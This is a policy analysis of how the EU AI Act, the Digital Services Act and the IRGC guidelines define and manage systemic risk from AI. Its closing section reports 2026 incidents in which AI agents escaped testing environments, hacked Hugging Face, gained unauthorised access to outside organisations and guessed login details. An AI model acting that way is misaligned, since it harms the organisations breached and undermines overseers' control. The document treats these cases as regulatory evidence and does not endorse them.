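For example, suppose that in a country with a million young children, 96% of parents plan to have their child vaccinated against measles. A chatbot gives false warnings about the vaccine, and 20,000 of these parents change their minds. Four specialists study the case:

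- A computer scientist finds that the chatbot's previous version gave false warnings twice as often, and reports an improvement.
- An epidemiologist finds that vaccination has fallen to 94%, below the usual target of 95%, and warns of outbreaks.
- A lawyer finds that the parents made their own decisions and that nobody violated their rights.
- A sociologist finds that trust in doctors has fallen among parents who never used the chatbot.

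All four could be right and still disagree about whether the chatbot poses a systemic risk. More data would not settle the disagreement, because they measure different things. The epidemiologist has an accepted threshold, but nobody has one for trust or public debate. The time spans also differ. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* points out that a risk to health may concern one person in the short term, while a risk to democracy may develop over decades and affect millions.

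Governments often have to act before scientists agree on a theory, and Palumbo mentions tolerating several methods for a time as a possibility. The Code of Practice avoids much of the problem by listing specific risks, since a provider does not need a theory of society to test whether its model helps with cyberattacks. But a provider looking beyond that list, at "society as a whole", has no agreed way to tell how close society is to failing.

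### Impact on the Union market

The Act does mention one thing that could count as a system, the EU's single market. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the "Union market", due either to a model's reach or to negative effects on the five interests. A narrow reading would limit this to economic or commercial effects. Hacker and colleagues suggest that this limit could come from the Act's legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and from its roots in product safety law. They reject the narrow reading because discrimination and false information can do great harm without much visible effect on trade.

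The narrow reading would also rank harms strangely. If biased lending cost small firms €500 million and false stories about an election cost businesses €5 million, the lending would have a hundred times the impact, however many voters the stories deceived. Large-scale discrimination might still qualify because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, bias in hiring keeps employers from finding the best workers, and bias in lending cuts people off from capital. But violations of the right to equal treatment would then count only because of their economic cost.

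Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading. Scholars since Karl Polanyi, the economic historian, have argued that law and institutions create markets and shape how they work. On this view, fundamental rights help constitute the EU's market, so serious damage to them is itself an impact on the market. The wider reading also fits the Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights and its many rules on matters outside commerce. Hacker and colleagues admit that the wording is not conclusive, because it seems to require an impact on the market in addition to the negative effects.

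Palumbo reaches a similar result by comparing the AI Act with the DSA. The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and doesn't mention the market, although it too rests on Article 114. He thinks this difference in wording may not matter in practice, since both laws serve the internal market and large societal risks affect that market at least indirectly. But the same comparison could support the opposite conclusion, since legislators left the market out of the DSA and included it in the AI Act two years later, presumably on purpose.

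The wider reading is probably better, because under the narrow one the five interests matter only as causes of economic loss. The main weakness of the wider reading is that the market requirement then excludes very little. Hacker and colleagues would accept this, since they want legislators to delete the requirement eventually. Until then, they recommend guidelines or a new recital clarifying that an impact on the market need not be purely economic.

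The OECD's scope in 2003 was very different, as it excluded systemic risks to markets and threats to economic and political stability. The table below compares that scope with the Act's market requirement using three invented cases, each assumed to meet the Act's other requirements.

| Harm | OECD in 2003 | The Act, narrow reading | The Act, wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trading models cause a stock market crash | Excluded | Included | Included |
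| A cyberattack stops ambulance dispatch for a week | Included | Included only if the economic effects are significant | Included |
| False stories destroy trust in an election | Excluded | Included only if the economic effects are significant | Included |

The difference arises partly because the OECD was choosing what to study, while the EU had to tie its rules to the single market.

### The Digital Services Act's list

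The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. Article 34(1) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "any systemic risks" from their services, and it names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

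According to the text quoted in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, these risks may stem from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The DSA therefore specifies the technical systems that produce the risk but, like the AI Act, does not specify which social systems are at risk.

Palumbo argues that the AI Act and the DSA use much the same concept of systemic risk, since they protect overlapping interests. Recital 118 of the AI Act supports this view. If a model is part of a very large platform that meets its risk-management duties under the DSA, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. By contrast, *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* finds that systemic risks in the two laws appear to differ, though they may come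 to overlap in practice.

The two laws can lead to different results. If a very large search engine's built-in AI gives the wrong date for an election, the error falls under the DSA's third group. If a stand-alone chatbot makes the same error, its provider must decide under the AI Act whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider may conclude that it is not, because such errors become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues therefore treat false statements as a prime example of a risk on which the laws may diverge.

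Companies and regulators have worked for several years with the term "systemic risk", which the DSA does not define. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators cooperate with the Commission, must report every year on the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks. It published its first report in November 2025 and its second in July 2026. The second draws on risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines, as well as audits, academic research and contributions from civil society.

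The risks in the second report include child abuse material, terrorist content and the sale of weapons, but also counterfeit goods, illegal offers of accommodation and violations of protected designations of origin, which reserve traditional names for particular regional products. Selling ordinary cheese under a protected regional name is illegal, but it is hard to say which social system it endangers. The missing definition only partly explains this breadth, because legislators put illegal content on the list, and one of the DSA's recitals gives counterfeit products as an example.

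The Board doesn't rank the risks by importance. The DSA requires the Board's reports to identify best practices for reducing them, but the Board has so far declined to call any practice "best" or even "good". It also states that its report is neither guidance on compliance nor an assessment of any company. In the first report, the regulators presented themselves as simply summarising public statements by companies and outside groups. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, warns readers not to accept this description uncritically. He calls the report an "inherently political overview" that also defends the DSA against accusations of censorship, and he notes that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems. The Board's second report includes risks that companies had not identified, if several independent experts corroborated them.

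In these reports, a systemic risk is roughly any risk on the statutory list that companies or outside experts report often. How often people report a risk is useful information, but it doesn't show that a system is close to failing. Thousands of complaints about counterfeit handbags could make that problem look more prominent than a slow loss of trust in elections, which few people would think to report.

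Still, researchers have done useful work without a definition. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) found that many of the difficulties outside researchers faced were practical rather than conceptual, and that they were able and willing to contribute possible cases. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* reports a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the key systemic risks. People can agree on clear cases without a definition, as Renn and his co-authors did when they started from the financial crisis and climate change.

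A definition of systemic risk matters more when someone has to decide which risks to leave out. In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Griffin (2025) calls the scope of the DSA's provisions "incredibly broad" and the values they protect vague and contestable. The Commission's investigations and the courts may eventually set limits, since the Board's reports do not prejudge either. The AI Act starts with more limits than the DSA because it defines systemic risk, for example by linking it to high-impact capabilities. Those limits concern a risk's source, its effect on the market and how it spreads, but they don't help anyone decide when society as a whole is in danger.

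### Thirteen kinds of large-scale harm

Some researchers take the Act's definition to cover almost any large-scale harm from AI. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* adopts the definition in Article 3(65) and interprets it as referring to "large-scale societal risks", while acknowledging that "systemic risk" has a different meaning in finance. The reviewers searched three academic databases for writing on AI that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm", "existential risk" or "societal impact". After removing duplicates, they had 1,452 documents. Three researchers independently screened all of these, checked 112 more closely and kept 86.

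These 86 documents yielded 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include discrimination, environmental damage, concentrated power, warfare, and harm to animals or to AI that might be capable of suffering. Connections between systems appear only among the sources, which include "algorithmic monoculture", in which a few models dominate, and failures that cascade through AI networks. The list also includes very different sources, such as terrorists' access to AI and business models that rely on advertising. A harm can therefore belong to one of the 13 categories without any failure spreading from one system to another.

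*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* criticises the Act for this breadth. It says the definition "arguably equates" systemic risk with large-scale harm and overlooks unpredictable cascades between connected systems. The criticism has some force, but the article quotes only the part of the definition about negative effects on the five interests. It omits the requirements about high-impact capabilities, the market and the value chain, which make the legal category narrower than large-scale harm.

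The review is good evidence that academics discuss a wide range of large-scale harms from AI, and it gives providers and regulators a useful checklist. It does not show that all 13 kinds of harm are likely, because the reviewers did not assess plausibility. They also read the documents quickly for this first version, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed.

The review also cannot settle what the Act means, because its search terms, such as "societal impact", already assumed a broad interpretation. Article 3(65) requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. The reviewers did not apply this requirement and included writing on AI in general, so some of the 13 categories may fall outside the Act.

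The reviewers also conclude that these risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident. If so, an assessor who waits for a visible breakdown will notice much of the harm too late. For example, trust in courts or elections could decline gradually even while every model involved passes its tests.

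## How systemic risks should be managed: the IRGC's guidelines and the AI Act's duties

In 2018 the IRGC published a procedure for managing risks such as a gradual decline of trust in courts or elections, which many organisations contribute to and none can reverse alone. Article 55 of the AI Act has a related aim, but it places duties only on providers of models in the systemic-risk category. The IRGC's guidelines are voluntary for organisations such as hospitals and ministries, but a provider can be fined for neglecting its duties under the Act.

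### The IRGC's seven steps

The guidelines are for any organisation that depends on a complex system. A hospital group preparing for a long computer failure, for example, would first explore its system and set the boundaries. It would list the services it must keep running, then the suppliers and networks they depend on. The IRGC calls boundaries "a necessary yet artificial construct", because where an organisation draws them affects which risks it notices. If the group looks only at its own buildings, it may overlook that all its drug wholesalers use the same data centre. It can seldom learn this alone, so the IRGC advises it to exchange information with the organisations around it.

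The second step is to write scenarios, which are often stories about how a disturbance might spread and don't need probabilities. They should include unlikely events that could stop the whole organisation. The IRGC compares them to the stress tests that show how banks would cope with financial shocks. It also wants planners to consider connected systems as well as the future, which it calls "broadsight". In the third step, the board sets the organisation's goals and decides how much risk and uncertainty it will tolerate.

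In the fourth step, the organisation develops strategies together with others in the system. The hospitals and wholesalers might agree to use a second data centre, or to build breaks into their network that isolate a failure before it spreads. The fifth step deals with unanticipated obstacles and shocks. An organisation already facing a crisis can start there and skip the earlier steps for now.

The sixth step is to choose a strategy, test it on a small scale if possible, and assign responsibility for carrying it out. The IRGC recommends robust strategies, which give acceptable results in several possible futures. Suppose that keeping no spare medicines costs the hospitals nothing in a normal year, €1 million after a one-day failure and €50 million after a month-long one. A reserve costs €3 million whatever happens. Going without a reserve is cheaper in two of the three futures, but the reserve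 is the robust choice because the hospitals can bear its cost in all three.

Finally, the organisation monitors the results and revises its strategy. The IRGC recommends deciding in advance to hold such reviews, an approach it calls "planned adaptive governance". Regulators already use it for air pollution limits and new medicines. One drawback is that companies that invest for decades cannot be sure which rules will apply.

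### Three strategies and a navigator

The IRGC proposes three broad strategies, which an organisation can combine. One is to support a system's ability to organise and repair itself. In the hospital example, local pharmacies might redistribute medicines among themselves without waiting for instructions. The IRGC warns that some systems lack this ability, and that others may settle into a state their managers do not want.

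Another is to intervene early, by preventing a harmful shift, reducing its causes, adapting to it or transforming the system. How early the intervention must begin depends on what is driving the change. A government that limits catches can save a fishery in less than a decade, but if shoreline construction is the cause, restoring the shoreline takes about four decades to have the same effect. Interventions can also backfire. Higher dykes make people feel safe enough to build more houses behind them, so a breach does more damage.

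The third strategy is to prepare for disruption. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, American authorities planned for failures of critical infrastructure, and according to the IRGC these plans were fully effective when Harvey and Irma struck in 2017. That assessment seems generous, since both storms still caused enormous damage.

The IRGC also recommends appointing a process manager, or "navigator", to coordinate this work. The navigator brings in outside experts, gets departments to share what they know, and makes sure that somebody in the organisation takes charge of systemic risks. The IRGC compares the navigator to the transition teams that prepare new American presidents for office. Leaders still decide how to balance short-term and long-term goals, and the IRGC admits that they may neglect a risk because they expect it to materialise after they have left.

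### Why no one can act on the whole system

The IRGC writes that everyone is responsible for part of a system but "no one has the legitimacy to act on the entire system". Legitimacy here means a right to decide that others accept. For example, a hospital director is responsible for the patients in one building and can buy a generator for them, but cannot order the power company to repair its lines, even if that would protect more people. The power company's managers also lack the authority to tell hospitals what to do.

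Shared benefits make the problem worse. Suppose a backup network would cost €10 million and be worth €3 million to each of ten hospitals. Together they would gain a net €20 million, but a hospital that built it alone would lose €7 million, and each would do best if the others paid. A navigator can propose that every hospital contribute €1 million, but cannot force any of them to pay.

The IRGC recommends aligning incentives and involving everyone affected, which it says can create the missing legitimacy. It cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol was very successful, but it is a binding treaty, so it is stronger evidence for cooperation backed by law than for voluntary coordination.

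### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act creates an authority with powers that a navigator lacks, although only over one part of the system. According to the text on RGPD's *Article 55* page and the rest of that article, providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those of other general-purpose model providers:

- They must evaluate the model using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it cause harm.
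- They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, since a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards.

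Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. Most of the practical detail is therefore in the Code of Practice.

Only the Commission supervises these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces the procedural rules that entered into force on 10 August 2026. These rules set out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts to evaluate it, and how a provider can respond before the Commission imposes a fine.

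The Act's scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the Commission and can also issue alerts about models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request corrective measures. A third of the members can authorise a request for information. Under the implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, national authorities can also ask for the panel's help.

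The AI Office has a small staff to exercise these considerable powers. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These could bring in information that testing models would not.

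### The steps and the duties compared

The table sets the IRGC's steps beside the nearest duties in the Act and the Code.

| IRGC step | Nearest duty for a provider | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explore the system | Analyse the model and the sources of its risks | Partial |
| 2. Develop scenarios | Write scenarios for each selected risk | Partial |
| 3. Decide what is tolerable | Define risk tiers and judge whether the risk is acceptable | Close |
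| 4. Develop strategies with others | Consult outside experts and evaluators | Partial |
| 5. Handle unexpected shocks | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Partial |
| 6. Decide, test and implement | Test the model, add safeguards and assign responsibility | Close |
| 7. Monitor and revise | Monitor the model after release and update the assessment | Close |

The procedures are most alike in the later steps. A provider that follows the Code must name the people responsible for managing risk, continue to monitor the model after release, and review its overall approach at least once a year. However, it mainly monitors its own model. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to regulation in ways that can move harm to less visible areas. Paz does not measure this effect, but the possibility is a good reason to monitor the market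 as well as the model. For example, a bank might respond to stricter rules by switching to a small, less thoroughly tested model.

The Act goes further than the guidelines in some respects. The IRGC does not cover how to test a product or protect it from theft. More importantly, its procedure helps an organisation manage risks to itself, while Article 55 requires a provider to reduce risks to other people. These aims can conflict. For example, a bank that fears a crisis can protect itself by refusing to lend to other banks, which may bring the crisis about. The IRGC encourages cooperation and wider social goals, but its procedure does not require a board to adopt them.

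The Act's largest gap concerns scenarios that cross several sectors. Providers cannot by themselves trace the connections between organisations, yet Article 55 gives them no right to the information they would need and does not require them to plan jointly with the organisations at risk.

The Act also lacks public deliberation on how much risk is tolerable, but the IRGC's guidelines give the public only a limited role in that decision. They leave it to the organisation's board, which should consult "important internal stakeholders". Outsiders join when the organisation develops its strategies, and the public joins the final decision only "where appropriate". The IRGC says that a democracy will probably need broad deliberation before it makes policy on systemic risks. The OECD had gone further in 2003, recommending that the people affected help define the problem from the start.

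The Act gives the public a limited role through the Advisory Forum, which advises on standards and on putting the Act into practice. According to Agence Europe, the forum's 174 members come from universities, civil society and industry. A patients' group could use the forum to object to a weak standard, but the forum's members have no vote on whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

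The third gap is recovery. Article 55 mentions corrective measures after an incident, which a provider can carry out by repairing or withdrawing its model, but it doesn't require a plan for getting the model's users back to work. If 1,000 companies depend on a model and the Commission orders its recall, all of them lose it at once, including those that had no problems with it. Even successful enforcement could therefore cause the kind of disruption that the Act aims to prevent, unless the companies have alternatives ready.

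### What other EU laws add

Despite these gaps, the EU plans for such disruptions through other laws, which place the relevant duties on the organisations that depend on AI.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 comes closest to the IRGC's approach. It requires national governments to assess risks to essential services, including how far sectors such as energy, health and water depend on one another. Governments then identify the operators of these services, who must assess their own risks and take measures to withstand and recover from incidents. The directive covers much of what Article 55 leaves out of the first two steps, and it adds recovery.

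Cybersecurity law covers more organisations. The NIS2 Directive, also from 2022, requires medium-sized and large organisations in many important sectors to keep backups, plan for disasters and check their suppliers' security. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. National authorities can also work with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess supply chains that matter to the whole Union. The European Commission (2026) says the Cyber Solidarity Act strengthens the EU's ability to detect, prepare for and respond to the largest attacks.

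The financial sector has the most detailed rules. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. They also need continuity plans and, for their most important services, a way to leave a supplier without serious disruption. European financial supervisors can designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. If ten banks buy fraud detection software that runs on the same model, the registers could help supervisors discover this, provided the registers list the model's developer as well as the software's seller. The banks would also have to prepare for losing the service, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not require of the model's provider.

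Together these laws cover most of the IRGC's procedure, but different authorities hold the findings. The AI Office receives the providers' assessments of their models, governments know which services depend on one another, and financial supervisors hold the banks' registers. Suppose a provider estimates that its new model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power company from 0.1% to 1%, and a government separately finds that a blackout there would close 40 hospitals. Neither the provider nor the government can calculate from its own files that the expected number of hospital closures has risen from 0.04 to 0.4 a year.

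The Commission is best placed to combine such findings, because governments must also send it the results of their resilience assessments, sector by sector. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan* says that the Commission has responded to AI-assisted hacking by working with governments, AI providers and industry. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. However, Article 55 does not require anyone to compare a provider's assessment with a national map of dependencies. None of the other laws gives a single body the task of combining all these findings either, so whether it happens depends largely on officials' initiative.

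### Political choices in private hands

Even with complete information, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, tests might show that a safeguard stops nine out of ten people who seek help with a biological weapon, but also turns away 2,000 students and researchers with legitimate questions each month. Somebody would still have to judge whether stopping the misuse justifies turning those students and researchers away.

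Palumbo's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025) argues that EU law might not allow companies to make such choices. Both the AI Act and the DSA require companies to protect contested values that legislators left undefined, and to balance those values against fundamental rights. Since its 1958 judgment in *Meroni v High Authority*, the EU's court has allowed legislators to delegate clearly defined powers but required them to make political choices themselves.

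Two kinds of choice are especially relevant here: how to balance competing interests in a controversial matter, and when to permit a serious interference with fundamental rights. In a case about guarding the EU's sea borders, the court held that only the legislature could decide which powers coast guards should have for restricting people's liberty. Palumbo concludes that systemic risk management involves both kinds of choice and may therefore breach the EU's treaties. He also warns that it makes arbitrary decisions more likely and accountability harder to enforce for public policy that private companies carry out.

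His argument is stronger for the DSA than for the AI Act. A platform that hides lawful posts to protect public debate restricts what its users can say, whereas a provider's refusal to help design a nerve agent raises few comparable objections. Most of the Code's four mandatory risks are of this second kind. The argument applies better to risks to "society as a whole", where companies have much more freedom to decide what to protect. The court has not yet decided whether a duty to manage risk can breach these limits.

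Carey is more concerned with who defines the risks. More than a thousand interested parties contributed to the Code, including companies whose models it covers. Carey argues that companies could use their expertise to narrow its scope to risks they can measure technically. He points to a draft that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list every provider must examine to the list it only has to consider. He also cites research into online gambling to argue that companies can use a code to promote a morality that suits their industry.

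There is a good case for letting providers assess their own models. They know those models best, as Carey accepts, and an authority that did every assessment itself would probably do many of them badly. Independent experts, not the companies, drafted the Code, and the Commission can reject a provider's assessment, test the model itself and order changes. Leaving every decision to legislators would be slow, since the Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

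This reply works better against Carey than against Palumbo. Palumbo's objection applies to the Commission as well as to companies, because neither is the EU's legislature. A better answer to Palumbo would be to separate measurement from judgement. Factories, for example, measure their own emissions against limits that public authorities set. Legislators could similarly specify how much additional risk of a serious cyberattack is unacceptable and leave providers to estimate the risk. This would be difficult while the estimates remain so uncertain, and almost impossible for harm to public debate, but it would make clear who had made the political choice.

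### The first enforcement cases

Events in 2026 were an early test of whether the Commission reviews providers' work in practice. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a further incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details.

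OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked providers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, how they monitor use, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. A Commission spokesman had already warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These actions are some evidence against the fear that the Commission would accept whatever companies chose to tell it, though a request for information is a much weaker measure than a fine or a recall.

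The incidents also exposed uncertainty about what companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even this report was compulsory. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent entered a hospital's network and left without damaging anything, the incident might not meet this definition, but anyone following the IRGC's advice to watch for early signals would want to know about it.

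A more basic dispute is whether the Act applies to these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers in Constantin's report argue that this puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. This supports the Commission's position for models that have been or are later released, but leaves more doubt about models that are never released.

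The Commission also considered the incidents together. It says it convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape human control and how well people can monitor them. Each company could investigate its own test environment, but an authority that supervises all the companies can also find out whether they made the same mistake.
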